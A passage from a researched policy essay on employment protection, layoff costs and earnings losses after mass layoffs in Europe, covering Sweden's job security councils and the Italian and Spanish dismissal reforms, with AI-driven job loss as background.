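The movement of workers helps the wider economy mainly when it takes them to better firms. Fluchtmann, Hijzen and Puymoyen studied this for the OECD's 2025 *Employment Outlook*, using records that link workers to their employers in 17 countries from 2000 to 2019. Direct moves between employers were about as common as moves into and out of work, but they accounted for nearly all of the shift of workers towards more productive, higher-paying firms.

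Direct moves between jobs added 0.9 percentage points a year to both wage and productivity growth. Movement into and out of work offset most of this, so reallocation as a whole added only 0.3 points, or 22% of productivity growth. The rest came from workers who stayed with their employers, as those firms learned and innovated. This suggests that a flexible labour market is not the main source of growth. The productivity figures cover nine of the countries.

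The OECD's summary of the same *Outlook* describes the direct moves as voluntary and contrasts them with "involuntary employment transitions", which do not bring the same gains. *Employment Protection Works*, by the union body TUAC, uses this distinction to argue that weaker protection mostly increases involuntary movement, which largely offsets the gains from voluntary moves.

The data do not fully support the union argument. Fluchtmann and colleagues attribute the negative effect of movement into and out of work mainly to young people, who tend to start their careers in less productive firms, rather than to layoffs. The records also do not show why anyone left a job. Direct moves are inferred to be voluntary because they tend to lead to better firms. Since the data are annual, a clerk who was dismissed in February and found work in June could appear as a direct mover.

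A cautious reading is that workers who choose when to move tend to move to better firms, and there is little sign that dismissed workers do the same. This weakens the case for easy dismissal as a way to raise productivity, but it does not settle whether strict rules are better, because strict rules also reduce the vacancies that voluntary movers need. Fluchtmann and colleagues make this point and warn against overly strict protection.

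They also suggest that obstacles facing workers may matter more than obstacles facing firms. Occupational licensing covers up to 30% of jobs in some countries, and non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival after they leave, may cover up to a quarter of workers. A government could loosen both without making dismissal easier. The gains might be modest, though, since job moves increased only slightly when Austria banned non-compete clauses for low-paid workers in 2006.

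Direct moves added 1.0 point a year to productivity growth when unemployment was below its usual level, but only 0.7 when it was above. For wage growth, the figures were 1.2 and 0.6 points. If AI caused a large wave of layoffs, the moves that do the most good would probably become rarer just as more people needed them.

### Why firms should pay for layoffs

The best firing cost may still be above zero. Employers do not count the public cost of a dismissal, so some dismissals that benefit the company cost society more than they save. In *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection. A first pass*, Blanchard and Tirole (2006) worked out what the company should pay.

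Their model has cautious workers who want insurance against losing their jobs, and firms that care only about average profit. A firm hires a worker and then learns how much her work is worth. If it is worth too little, the firm can let her go. In the simplest version, the best arrangement is for the state to pay her enough benefit that she is no worse off unemployed, and to charge the firm a layoff tax of exactly the same amount:

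layoff tax = unemployment benefit

Suppose the clerk earns €36,000 a year and would get €24,000 in benefits if she lost her job. Being out of work would also be worth €12,000 a year to her, because she could do odd jobs or look after her children without paying for childcare. Software then reduces the value of her work to the company to €30,000. Without a layoff tax, the company dismisses her to save €6,000. The economy loses €30,000 of output and gains €12,000 from her free time, while taxpayers pay the €24,000 in benefits. With a €24,000 layoff tax, it is cheaper for the company to keep her.

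Now suppose software reduces the value of her work to €10,000. Keeping her would lose the company €26,000, which is more than the tax, so it lets her go. The tax prevents wasteful layoffs but still allows useful ones like this, where her time is worth more outside the company than in it.

In this simple version, firms could achieve the same result without the state by paying the €24,000 to the worker as severance. If the model also includes the distress of losing a job, which no benefit makes up for, the firm should pay more than the worker receives. Severance pay alone cannot achieve this, and the surplus should go to cutting payroll taxes.

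By this argument, Danish employers pay too little, because taxpayers fund most of the unemployment benefits. The American system is closer to the principle because it raises a firm's unemployment insurance contributions when it lays people off, although the benefits are low.

Several assumptions in Blanchard and Tirole's model, which they call a "first pass," look weak for a wave of AI layoffs. The model covers a single period, so an unemployed worker cannot find another job and a firm that lets someone go cannot hire again. It also assumes that one firm's bad luck is unrelated to another's, so there is never a general slump. When many firms lay people off together, the tax may come due just when they are short of cash. Blanchard and Tirole do consider firms that cannot afford the full tax, and in that case some of the cost has to fall elsewhere.

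The model also assumes that wages adjust until firms are willing to hire, whereas in the hiring example the clerk's pay was fixed. Lazear's work on severance pay also depends on whether wages can adjust. If the whole €20,000 goes to the worker, she and the company can offset the rule by agreeing a lower salary. At a 40% yearly risk of the job ending, the company would offer her €8,000 a year less. Over the job's average length of two and a half years, she would give up €20,000 in pay, and she would get €20,000 back when it ended. The company would make the same profit as without the severance law, so it would hire her.

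In practice, a worker earning €36,000 may be unable to live on €28,000 while she waits for severance pay, and a minimum wage or collective agreement may forbid the cut. She must also trust the company to be solvent when the money is due. Legal fees go to lawyers rather than to her, so a lower salary to cover them would leave her poorer. Lazear's analysis of European data suggested that severance pay requirements reduced employment, so wages had not fully adjusted.

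In a later, more optimistic model by Fella and Tyson, wages adjust enough to offset most of a severance payment well above what the worker and employer would have chosen, even when workers cannot insure themselves fully. The effect on jobs is small. This fits Bassanini and Garnero's result that severance pay had no clear link with hiring, while reinstatement did. A worker and an employer can fairly easily adjust the salary to account for a payment, but it is much harder to account for the chance that a judge will order reinstatement two years later.

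### Rules that are strict enough and rules that are too strict

The OECD argued in 2026 that very strict and very weak dismissal rules are both harmful. Georgieff counts damage to a dismissed worker's health among the costs that firms tend to ignore. He also argues that protection strengthens workers' bargaining position, which could help them keep a share of the gains if AI concentrates growth in large firms. American survey data support the Swedish findings on notice, since employed job seekers got better offers than unemployed ones.

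On the other side, he cites industry studies that linked strict rules to less movement of workers from weak firms to productive ones, and studies of individual reforms that found slower productivity growth inside firms. Strict rules can also slow the adoption of new technology and encourage firms to use temporary contracts instead of permanent ones.

It is hard to know at what point dismissal rules become too strict. Georgieff's chapter describes the rules in force and does not estimate the effects of recent reforms, so it gives governments no target score. The studies of worker flows do not provide one either. Bassanini and Garnero assumed that each extra point on the OECD scale has the same effect, and they found similar results when they tested a different form of the relationship, so there is no obvious threshold at which moderate protection becomes harmful.

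The type of dismissal rule may be a better guide than the total score. A layoff tax or a notice period makes the cost of dismissal predictable, so a company can plan for it when it hires. A long dispute over whether the dismissal was lawful is harder to plan for, and the worker may gain little from the delay. Georgieff also advises designing dismissal rules together with unemployment benefits and help with finding work, which is close to Blanchard and Tirole's argument that the cost to the employer should depend on what the state pays the worker.

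## Earnings after mass layoffs in seven European countries

In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) measured the earnings losses of about 647,000 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Danish and Swedish workers lost least, while workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost two to three times as much. These results give only limited support to flexicurity, because Sweden and France have strict dismissal rules and their workers did about as well as Denmark's.

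Earlier studies of single countries could not settle how the countries rank, because each defined a layoff differently. *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists the conflicting results. Bennett and Ouazad put the earnings loss for Danish men at 23% after five years, while Roulet put it at 12% for Danish workers. Leombruni, Razzolini and Serti found a loss of only 9% for Italians, which would make the loss smaller in Italy than in Denmark.

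### How the comparison works

All seven countries keep administrative records that link workers to their employers, and Bertheau and colleagues applied the same rules to each set. They studied workers aged 50 or under who had been with the same employer for at least three years, at a workplace with at least 50 staff. The age limit keeps early retirement from distorting the results. Workers counted as displaced if they left in a year when the workplace cut at least 30% of its jobs, because few people who leave during cuts that deep have chosen to resign. The researchers excluded anyone whose old employer rehired them within five years. They also excluded cases where more than a fifth of the leavers moved together to another firm, since those were probably mergers or outsourcing.

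They then paired each displaced worker with someone who had not been through such a layoff but was of the same sex, worked in the same industry, and was similar in age, length of service, workplace size and past earnings. The comparison worker could still resign later or lose a job in some other way.

The method is an event study. It counts the year of each layoff as year zero, whether that was 1995 or 2012, and tracks the earnings gap between laid-off workers and their matches before and after. Suppose the insurance clerk and her match both earned €36,000 three years before her layoff. Five years after it, she earns €34,000 and her match earns €39,000. The layoff has therefore lowered her annual pay by €5,000, or 14% of her old salary. This estimate assumes that her pay would have grown like her match's without the layoff, which is reasonable because the two groups' earnings moved together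 before the layoffs.

### Losses after one year and five years

| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in the chance of having any paid work in year five | Workers in a mass layoff each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 17.9% | 11.5% | 3.6 points | 2.8% |
| Sweden | 19.6% | 11.4% | 4.1 points | 1.3% |
| France | 19.6% | 12.3% | 5.7 points | 0.7% |
| Austria | 39.0% | 22.0% | 9.1 points | 2.6% |
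| Portugal | 35.5% | 24.5% | 17.3 points | 1.9% |
| Italy | 39.6% | 27.9% | 17.6 points | 3.4% |
| Spain | 45.7% | 32.6% | 15.6 points | 1.8% |

For a clerk on €36,000, the average loss in the first year would be about €6,400 in Denmark and €16,500 in Spain. After five years it would still be €4,100 in Denmark and €11,700 in Spain. Layoffs hurt workers even under flexicurity, since the average Danish worker was still more than a tenth behind after five years.

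### People who never go back to work

Most of the difference in earnings losses between north and south comes from people who stop working altogether. Bertheau and colleagues counted someone as employed if she had at least one day of paid work in the year, so the fourth column of the table covers only people with none. In a rough calculation that assumes each of them would have earned the average wage, absence from work explains about 14 of the 16 points between the Italian and Danish losses in year five, and all of the gap between Portugal and Denmark. It explains a little over half of the gap between Spain and Denmark, because Spaniards who did find work also took large pay cuts.

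Among people laid off in 2010, about 20% in Sweden, Denmark and France had not found a job a year later, compared with 30–40% in Italy and Spain and an even higher share in Portugal. After five years, 15–25% of the workers in these three southern countries had never returned to work. 2010 was a bad year to lose a job in southern Europe, but the pattern is similar when all years are included. Permanent withdrawal from work accounts for 75–80% of the employment effect there.

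These workers were in their thirties and forties and had held steady jobs. In Italy, those who left the workforce for good were 10 percentage points more likely to be women than the other displaced workers. In Sweden and Denmark, the difference was 2–3 points.

Gaps in the records make the southern figures look somewhat worse than they are. Only the Swedish data include income from self-employment, so an Italian clerk who opened a shop would appear to earn nothing. The Portuguese data include only jobs held in October. Bertheau and colleagues concluded that missing self-employment and public-sector jobs were unlikely to explain most of the differences in employment between countries.

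### Losing a better-paying employer

People who found new jobs mostly earned less in them. After five years, their daily pay was lower than that of their matches by about 4% in Denmark and 17% in Spain. This is partly because some firms pay more than others for the same work by similar people. Economists call this difference the employer wage premium and estimate it from people who change firms. If workers who join a certain insurer typically gain 8%, and those who leave it typically lose 8%, the 8% comes from the firm rather than the workers.

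Bertheau and colleagues estimated each firm's pay premium from workers outside their sample, so that the layoffs could not distort the estimate. They then compared the premiums at displaced workers' old and new employers. Moving to a lower-paying firm explained about a third of the wage loss in Spain, roughly half in Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Austria, two thirds in France and all of it in Portugal. An Austrian clerk who had earned €3,000 a month would earn about €320 a month less than a matched worker who was not laid off, with about €180 of that gap due to her new employer's lower pay scale.

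Retraining may do little to recover this part of the loss, because the clerk still has the skills she was paid for. She needs a job at another firm that pays well and enough time to find it, which is another argument for long notice periods.

### How solid the ranking is

The estimated losses depend heavily on the choice of comparison workers. In the 2022 version, Bertheau and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison workers who stayed with the same employer throughout. Denmark's estimated earnings loss after five years rose from 11.6% to 25.3%, close to Portugal's, which rose only from 24.3% to 27.0%. Sweden had the smallest loss at 17.1%, while Italy's was 77.2%.

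The stricter test is closer to the everyday idea of comparing a laid-off worker with a colleague who kept her job. But it selects the comparison group by what happened to its members later, leaving out those who had bad luck or moved on, and this exaggerates the earnings loss from a layoff. The main estimates avoid that problem and are the better ones to use. The Swedish loss is low under both methods, but the Danish advantage over Portugal nearly disappears under the stricter one.

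Differences in the workers do not explain the earnings losses in southern Europe. Three years after a layoff, the loss in Italy was 16.6 points larger than in Denmark, and the mix of workers and firms explained none of that gap. The loss in Austria was 9.8 points larger than in Denmark, but the mix explained 8.5 of those points, mostly through the type of employer. This is therefore weak evidence against Austrian institutions.

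Severance pay could also have skewed the ranking, but probably not by much. The Danish, French and Swedish records count it as earnings and the other four do not, which makes losses look smaller in the three countries that have the smallest losses. But most severance is paid in the year of the layoff, and the table starts a year later. Spanish tax records, which do include severance, gave almost the same results for the later years.

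The figures exclude government benefits, as the researchers explain in their VoxEU summary, *The unequal cost of job loss across countries*. They therefore leave out much of the support that Danish workers receive. Bertheau and colleagues suspect that the ranking would be similar for household income, because the countries with the smallest losses also have generous welfare states, but they call this speculation.

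The study also leaves out workers with under three years' service, workers over 50, staff at small workplaces and people looking for a first job. Because it covers only people who already had stable jobs, it cannot detect the harm that Lazear expected strict rules to do to new entrants.

### Strict law and small losses

The strictness of dismissal rules cannot alone explain how much workers lose. Among countries with strict rules, the earnings loss after five years ranges from 11% in Sweden to 33% in Spain. Sweden and France both score above the OECD average for strictness and Denmark scores below it, yet the three countries' losses are within a percentage point of each other. Sweden and France therefore do not fit the usual reading, that easy dismissal and good support keep Danish workers' losses small while strict rules make southern workers' losses large. German losses, which Bertheau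 and colleagues took from another study, are similar to Austria's.

If Sweden had the same mix of workers and firms as Denmark, it would do better than Denmark. By the 2022 estimates, Sweden's earnings loss after three years would be almost 5 points smaller, and France's about 2 points smaller.

Mass layoffs of this kind are also more common in Denmark, affecting 28 in every 1,000 workers in an average year, compared with 13 in Sweden and 7 in France. The loss per displaced worker is almost the same in Denmark and France, so each year's layoffs cost the Danish workforce nearly four times as much in lost earnings, relative to its pay, as in France. This does not prove that strict rules prevent layoffs, since Italy has some of the strictest rules in the OECD and the highest layoff rate in the study, at 34 per 1,000. Countries also differ in their mix of industries and firm sizes, and the data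 cover different years.

The kind of layoff studied probably explains part of the French result. French firms with more than 50 employees must draw up a plan to limit job losses if they want to lay off ten or more people within 30 days. Workers laid off this way can get special benefits that raise their income to as much as their full previous net salary for a year, along with counselling and training. The study covers cuts of at least 30% at workplaces of 50 or more, which means at least 15 people. Most of its French workers would therefore have had these rights, unlike a clerk whose temporary contract ran out at a small brokerage.

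### What predicts smaller losses

In the 2022 version, Bertheau and colleagues tried to work out which institutions matter. They estimated the earnings loss three years after a layoff for each country and year, and compared the 132 estimates with spending, dismissal law, benefits and union coverage at the time. The average loss was 21.5%.

Spending on active labour market policy was the best predictor of displaced workers' earnings losses. Losses were about 5 percentage points smaller in countries that devoted 10 percentage points more of their labour market budget to it. The pattern also held within countries over time, and training accounted for most of it. This fits evidence from Denmark, where Humlum and colleagues found that classroom training helped people change occupation after losing a job.

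Dismissal law did not predict the size of the losses, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. One extra point of strictness on the OECD's scale went with a loss 0.8 points larger, give or take about 11 points. In the fullest version of the analysis, more generous benefits went with larger earnings losses, an awkward result for flexicurity. People may search for longer when benefits are good, which lowers their earnings without necessarily making them worse off. The link between benefits and losses disappeared under a statistical method that keeps only the strongest predictors.

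The result for active policy is uncertain for several reasons. It rests on only seven countries. The active share of the budget also falls automatically when unemployment rises, because benefit payments grow, and layoffs cost workers most in those years. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Bertheau and colleagues adjusted for unemployment and got a similar result for training when they measured spending against GDP. But Danish losses had no marked trend between 1983 and 2017, although Denmark rebuilt its employment policy around activation in the middle of that period. If activation made a large difference to displaced workers, some improvement should be visible.

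The results also exclude any losses to other job seekers, such as those Gautier and colleagues found in Denmark. Lombardi, one of the researchers, describes the findings on institutions as correlational in the blog post *Long-term effects of losing a job are less severe in Northern Europe*. The 2023 journal article omits these findings and refers readers to the working paper.

### Sweden's job security councils

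Sweden combines strict dismissal law with early help for people who lose their jobs. Under the default "last in, first out" rule for mass layoffs, employers lay off their newest employees first unless they agree otherwise with the union. Long-serving workers are therefore safer than they would be in Denmark. The rule also shifts layoffs onto people with short service, many of whom the seven-country study excludes, so Sweden's figures may look better than they would if they covered all its laid-off workers.

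The help comes from job security councils, which unions and employers set up through collective agreements. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) traces them to the 1970s, when white-collar workers found the public employment service inadequate. By 2018 the agreements covered about 60% of the Swedish labour force.

Employers fund the councils through a fee, typically around 0.3% of wage costs, or about €108 a year for a clerk earning €36,000. A firm pays the same rate whether it lays off nobody or half its staff, so the fee spreads the cost of layoffs without discouraging them. Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax would instead charge firms that lay workers off.

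If the insurer gave the clerk notice, a council could provide her with a coach while she was still at work and on full pay. The coach would help her identify her skills, write applications and practise for interviews, and might arrange some training. Taking part is voluntary, and unlike a Danish caseworker, the coach has no duty to check whether she is looking for work.

Andersson produced the first causal estimate of how the scheme's help affects laid-off blue-collar workers. Workers qualified only after at least twelve months in a row with employers in the scheme, so she compared people just above and just below that threshold. Her data covered layoffs of five or more people between 2006 and 2012. The help had no measurable effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or what they earned over the next two years, but it did lead to jobs that lasted longer.

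That is a modest result for a scheme with such a good reputation. But Andersson's method covers only workers with about a year's service, many of whom lost their jobs in the financial crisis, while the seven-country study covers people with at least three years. Nobody has yet shown whether the councils help these longer-serving workers, whose small earnings losses made Sweden look so successful. They may well gain more from a coach, since they are more likely to be out of practice at applying for jobs, but that is a guess.

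Other evidence also favours early help. The OECD's *Back to Work*, a review of Swedish policy, attributes the country's relative success mainly to unions and employers jointly getting help to workers much faster than elsewhere, though it also criticises remarkable inequalities in how Sweden treats different workers. Long notice periods may matter as much as the coaching. In Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Displaced workers*, a summary of Swedish research, the gains to workers from longer notice outweighed the production their employers lost. The same research found that seeing a public caseworker who was one standard deviation better raised the chance of leaving unemployment within 90 days by 11%.

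### The 2022 reform and the study grant

The councils used to leave out most people whose employer had no collective agreement. In 2022 Sweden extended basic help to them through a new public body. The same reform changed dismissal law, with little net effect on the OECD's strictness score, and created a study grant for people with years of work behind them.

Kammarkollegiet's *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet* (2026), the first national follow-up by the agency that oversees Sweden's transition support, counted about 37,000 people a year starting the support between October 2022 and September 2025. It lasts up to twelve months and is for people losing a job because of redundancy, illness or the end of a temporary contract. Among those made redundant, half had started at least 60 to 80 days before their last day at work. People on temporary contracts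 typically started around the day the job ended, probably because they often learn late whether the employer will renew the contract.

About half of the people made redundant never became unemployed, compared with 40% of those whose temporary contracts ended and 30% of those who received extra support because of illness. Among everyone who started support, unemployment rose for six or seven months and was about 20% after twelve. The agency had no comparison group, so these figures don't measure how much the support helped. They do suggest that most redundant Swedish workers find something within a year.

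The study grant is the most distinctive part of the reform because people can use it before they lose a job. It replaces up to 80% of previous pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants need about eight years of work over the previous fourteen. The clerk could retrain as soon as she saw the insurer testing software on her claims, whereas the Danish system mostly pays for training after a layoff.

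Few people have used Sweden's transition study support so far. *Statistik över personer som har fått bifall på ansökan om omställningsstudiestöd* (2024), from the student finance agency CSN, shows about 6,100 approved applicants under 55 over the first three application rounds, most of them aged 40 or over. UKÄ, Sweden's higher education authority, reported a large number of applications, so low demand does not seem to be the obstacle. The eight-year work requirement rules out most young workers, who are also the most exposed to last-in, first-out layoffs.

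Separate support for people still in work helps them plan a career move or build new skills, and reaches about 7,000 people a year. After twelve months, roughly 60% of them were still at the same workplace and just over 2% were unemployed. This help may suit the changes described in AI Sweden's *New report on AI's impact on the labor market*. Its council of unions, employers and transition organisations found that AI was mainly changing tasks and skill requirements within occupations, and that jobs were not shifting rapidly between occupations.

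A sudden loss of many similar jobs would be harder for the Swedish system to handle. SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), written by a council of economists, says that most people made redundant in Sweden change jobs without major problems. Older, low-skilled people who lose manufacturing jobs in sparsely populated areas fare worst. The seven-country study excludes those over 50. Layoffs that are large relative to the local labour market damage incomes particularly severely and permanently. The economists expect AI to bring such problems to more highly educated workers.

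They also want the public employment service and the councils to work together more closely, ideally from the day a worker receives notice. They are wary of subsidising shorter working hours to keep jobs in shrinking firms. Demand for help can quickly become concentrated in one place. Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, had unusually many people in transition support for its size, which Kammarkollegiet attributes to the bankruptcy of the battery maker Northvolt.

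Applications to the councils can also surge nationwide. According to Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022), applications to the main white-collar council doubled between March and May 2020. Because the fee is a share of wages, a council's income falls when its members cut staff, just as more people need a coach.

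## Italy and Spain: loosening dismissal rules, then tightening temporary work

Sweden has strict dismissal rules, but its laid-off workers usually get early coaching and a long notice period. Italy and Spain also had strict rules but offered much less help, and their displaced workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as Sweden's. From the 1980s and 1990s, both countries tried to make hiring easier, starting with temporary contracts because this took nothing from people who already had permanent jobs. Spain also eased its dismissal rules somewhat in the 1990s, but both countries made their largest cuts to dismissal protection after the 2008 financial crisis. A few years later, they began restricting temporary contracts.

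### How the two tiers form

Suppose the insurance company is in Madrid in 2008 and needs another claims clerk at €3,000 a month. If it gives her an open-ended contract, dismisses her after four years and loses in court, it owes her about €17,750. Letting a nine-month temporary contract lapse costs it less than €1,000. The manager is unsure how much work there will be next year, so he offers the temporary contract. When it ends, keeping her would mean risking the larger payment, so he may replace her even if she is good at the job.

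A worker can spend years moving between temporary contracts. Employers have little reason to train her, and she never builds up the length of service that brings protection.

Rules that limit temporary hiring should prevent this, but employers often ignored them. Spain's rules were already fairly strict on paper, yet 24% to 27% of employees had temporary contracts from 2015 to 2021, among the highest shares in the OECD. Georgieff blames unclear rules, unions made up mostly of permanent staff, and the weak position of temporary workers, who gain little from suing an employer when they have few other job options.

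When the crisis hit Spain, temporary workers lost their jobs first. Almost a third of employees were on temporary contracts in 2007. Over the next two years, well over a million of those jobs disappeared, while the number of permanent employees hardly changed. Firms dismissed the workers who were cheapest to dismiss, many of whom were young or worked in construction. The temporary share of employees fell to about a quarter, but only because so many temporary workers had lost their jobs. Permanent staff lost theirs later, as the slump continued and whole firms closed.

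### Italy's Jobs Act

Article 18 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute gave unfairly dismissed workers at firms with more than 15 employees the right to return to their old job and recover lost pay and pension contributions. They could take money instead of the job, and the total cost to the employer could reach 36 months' pay. Francesconi and Sonedda (2024), in *Does Weaker Employment Protection Lower the Cost of Job Loss?*, put the number of cases at only about 3,000 a year, but argue that the possibility of reinstatement discouraged firms from hiring permanent staff.

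In June 2012, with Italy close to default, a technocratic government passed the Fornero reform, named after the labour minister. It limited reinstatement of dismissed workers, added a conciliation stage before court and capped most compensation at 24 months' pay. Matteo Renzi's government went further in 2015 with the Jobs Act. Trésor-Economics' *Labour market reforms in Italy* (2018), a French Treasury briefing, gives the act's motives as low labour force participation, dualism and stalled productivity. According to Caselli's *Labor Market Imperfections and Reforms* (2026), both reforms were meant to make dismissal costs more predictable.

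The Jobs Act did this with a formula. If a judge found that a dismissal for economic reasons was unjustified, the worker no longer got her job back. She received

compensation = 2 months' pay × years of service, but at least 4 months and at most 24

The clerk with four years' service would get eight months' pay, or €24,000, if her dismissal was unlawful. A company with a good economic reason for dismissing her owed nothing under this scale. The company could also offer her one month's pay for each year of service, or €12,000 tax-free, if she agreed not to sue. She would then have to choose between that sum now and the chance of €24,000 later.

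Judges could still order reinstatement for discriminatory dismissals, oral dismissals, and disciplinary dismissals where the alleged misconduct had never happened. In mass layoffs, an employer that broke the rules for choosing whom to dismiss now paid compensation instead of reinstating workers.

*Decreto legislativo 4 marzo 2015, n. 23* (2015) applied the new rules to manual workers, office staff and middle managers who started an open-ended contract after the decree took effect on 7 March 2015. It also covered temporary workers and apprentices whose contracts became permanent later. Firms with 15 or fewer employees paid half as much compensation as larger firms, up to six months' pay. If a small firm grew past that threshold by hiring under the new rules, the rules applied to all its staff, which removed one reason to stay small.

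Existing employees of larger firms kept their old rights, which made the reform easier to pass. It also meant that two clerks at the same firm, one hired in February 2015 and the other in April, had very different protection. Employees on the older contracts now had a reason not to change employer, which worked against the reform's aim of making the labour market more fluid.

### Higher productivity, but not higher pay

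Because the reform changed the rules mainly for firms with more than 15 employees, researchers can compare those firms with smaller ones. The OECD working paper *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy* (Ciminelli and Franco, 2025) made this comparison and found that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was on average 1% higher in the affected firms in each of the five years after the reform. Output per worker rose slightly more, partly because firms invested more in equipment. Labour's share of the value firms produced fell gradually and was 0.7 percentage points lower after five years.

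The affected firms were about 1% ahead throughout. The union body TUAC reports this gain as 1% a year, which could be misread as extra growth that would put them about 5% ahead by the fifth year.

The main charge against the Jobs Act in IPS Journal's *Fewer rights, bigger profits* is that workers as a group get none of the productivity gain. Suppose an insurer produces €1 million of value a year and pays 60% of it, or €600,000, to its staff. If value rises by 1% and labour's share falls to 59.3%, pay comes to about €599,000 and the owners' part rises from €400,000 to €411,000. The productivity gain is still real, and a government could have taxed part of it to pay for benefits or training.

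The effect on jobs is harder to isolate because the government introduced a generous subsidy for permanent hiring at almost the same time. *Newly employed in Italy* (2025), a conference paper, describes separating the two effects as very difficult. The comparison by firm size partly solves this problem, because firms of every size could claim the subsidy.

Francesconi and Sonedda compared workers whose jobs ended in the year after the 2012 reform with workers whose jobs had ended two years earlier. The job endings included resignations and expired temporary contracts. A year after the job ended, the later group was 7 percentage points less likely to be back in work, and pay on re-hiring was 15% lower. For a clerk who would otherwise have found a job at €2,700 a month, that is about €400 a month less. After nearly three years the gaps had shrunk to 1 point and 4%, partly because the comparison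 group was by then also under the new rules.

Young workers and people in southern Italy lost the most, although the government had presented the reform as a way to help young people into permanent jobs. The reform had no significant effect on the chance of finding a permanent job.

Francesconi and Sonedda's explanation is that employers treated a job loss as a stronger sign of a weak worker once dismissal became easier. Under the old rules, a firm that wanted a weak employee to leave often had to pay them to resign. Under the new rules, firms dismissed more of these employees, so other employers had more reason to suspect anyone who was out of work. This suspicion would be weaker if an insurer closed its whole claims department, because employers would not take the layoff as a judgement on any one clerk.

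Italy was also in a deep recession in 2012 and 2013, so the later group looked for work in a worse market. The study adjusted for this in several ways and compared groups close in time, but the 15% may still partly reflect the recession. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that looser rules quickly help unemployed people.

### The courts and the voters

Italy's predictable compensation for unfair dismissal lasted less than four years. In July 2018 a new government of the Five Star Movement and the League raised the range to between 6 and 36 months' pay. It kept the formula, according to a table of rulings from CSDLE, a labour-law research centre at the University of Catania. In November the Constitutional Court struck down the formula because a payment based only on length of service could not reflect the harm to a particular worker. Judges now choose an amount within the range,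 so the insurer's bill for the clerk, previously a known €24,000, could be anywhere from €18,000 to €108,000.

The Court also brought back some reinstatement. The 2012 reform had allowed judges to reinstate a worker when the economic reason for her dismissal plainly did not exist, and the Court ruled that they must, as Fisac CGIL's *Incostituzionale la modifica dell'articolo 18 introdotta dalla Fornero*, a union account, explains. Corte costituzionale's *Jobs Act* (2024) announced a similar rule for people hired since 2015. If the insurer claimed that software had replaced the clerk, but she proved that the insurer had given her work to a new recruit, a judge would give her the job back. If the software really did the work but the insurer had not looked for another post for her, she would get only money.

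Workers at small firms were the last to gain. In 2022 the Court found their compensation inadequate but left parliament to fix it, warning that it would act if parliament did not. In 2025 it removed the six-month limit on their compensation, according to the Corte costituzionale's *Ordinanza 131/2026* (2026). Compensation at small firms is still half the normal amount, so it now ranges from 3 to 18 months' pay.

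CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, tried to repeal the entire 2015 dismissal decree by referendum. The Constitutional Court allowed the vote but noted that repeal would not improve protection in every case (Corte costituzionale, *È ammissibile il referendum per l'abrogazione del decreto delegato attuativo*, 2025). Repeal would have restored the 2012 version of Article 18, which capped compensation at 24 months' pay, compared with 36 under the decree.

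Only 30.6% of eligible voters in Italy took part in the referendum of 8 and 9 June 2025, far below the 50% plus one needed for it to be valid (Gagliardi, *Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout*, 2025). Of those who voted, 88.93% supported repeal (Italy News, *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum*, 2025), which is about 27% of the electorate.

The result is poor evidence of what non-voters wanted. The governing parties opposed repeal, and Euronews (2025) reported that some politicians urged people not to vote. Low turnout is also normal, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* reports that only two of ten such referendums in thirty years reached the quorum. Turnout was 39.1% in Tuscany but under 24% in Sicily and Calabria, in the south, where the 2012 reform had most hurt people who lost their jobs.

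The Jobs Act has survived politically, but it no longer makes the cost of unfair dismissal predictable. A company that dismisses someone unfairly in 2026 faces a wider range of possible payments than it would have in 2015.

### Spain's reforms of 2012 and 2021

Spain loosened its dismissal rules further in February 2012, when unemployment was above 20% and still rising. The reform cut the standard compensation for unfair dismissal from 45 to 33 days' pay per year of service, a rate that had applied to some permanent contracts since 1997, and lowered the maximum from 42 to 24 months' pay. Workers kept the old rate for years they had already served. Mariano Rajoy's government also made it easier to justify dismissals on economic grounds, for which employers owe only 20 days' pay per year of service, and stopped requiring official approval for mass layoffs.

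The table shows what the insurer would owe a clerk on €36,000 a year.

| Length of service | Fair economic dismissal | Unfair dismissal, old rate | Unfair dismissal, 2012 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | €1,480 | €3,330 | €2,440 |
| 4 years | €7,890 | €17,750 | €13,020 |
| 10 years | €19,730 | €44,380 | €32,550 |

After the 2012 reform, the share of Spanish employees on temporary contracts stayed at around a quarter for the rest of the decade, even though cheaper dismissal should have made firms more willing to hire permanently. The economy was recovering for much of that time, and firms tend to rehire on temporary contracts first, but the reform did not end the divide between permanent and temporary workers. Letting a temporary contract expire still cost less than a dismissal, and employers could easily use temporary contracts for permanent work.

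Spain's 2021 reform, in force from March 2022, restricted temporary contracts directly. It abolished the "work and service" contract, which firms had used for almost any project, shortened training contracts and made employers justify temporary hiring more strictly. It also raised the fines for misuse and applied them per worker instead of per firm. This mattered because employers had often ignored the rules.

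Unions and employers' organisations had agreed the reform with Pedro Sánchez's government, but parliament approved it by only one vote, after an opposition member voted for it by mistake. The reform did not change the dismissal payments set in 2012.

Georgieff reports that the share of employees on permanent contracts rose from about 74% at the end of 2021 to 84% in early 2024. Temporary workers made up 15–16% of employees in 2024, still more than the 12% average for the EU countries in the OECD. Studies that Georgieff cites attribute much of the shift to permanent contracts to the reform and find little effect on total employment.

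The reform extended the use of "open-ended intermittent" contracts from seasonal work to many other activities. Workers on these contracts stay employed by the company but come in only when there is work, with no legal minimum number of hours. The contracts accounted for less than a fifth of the rise in permanent employment and covered only 5.2% of employees in early 2024, although critics had feared that firms would simply move people onto them.

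### Whether the new permanent jobs last

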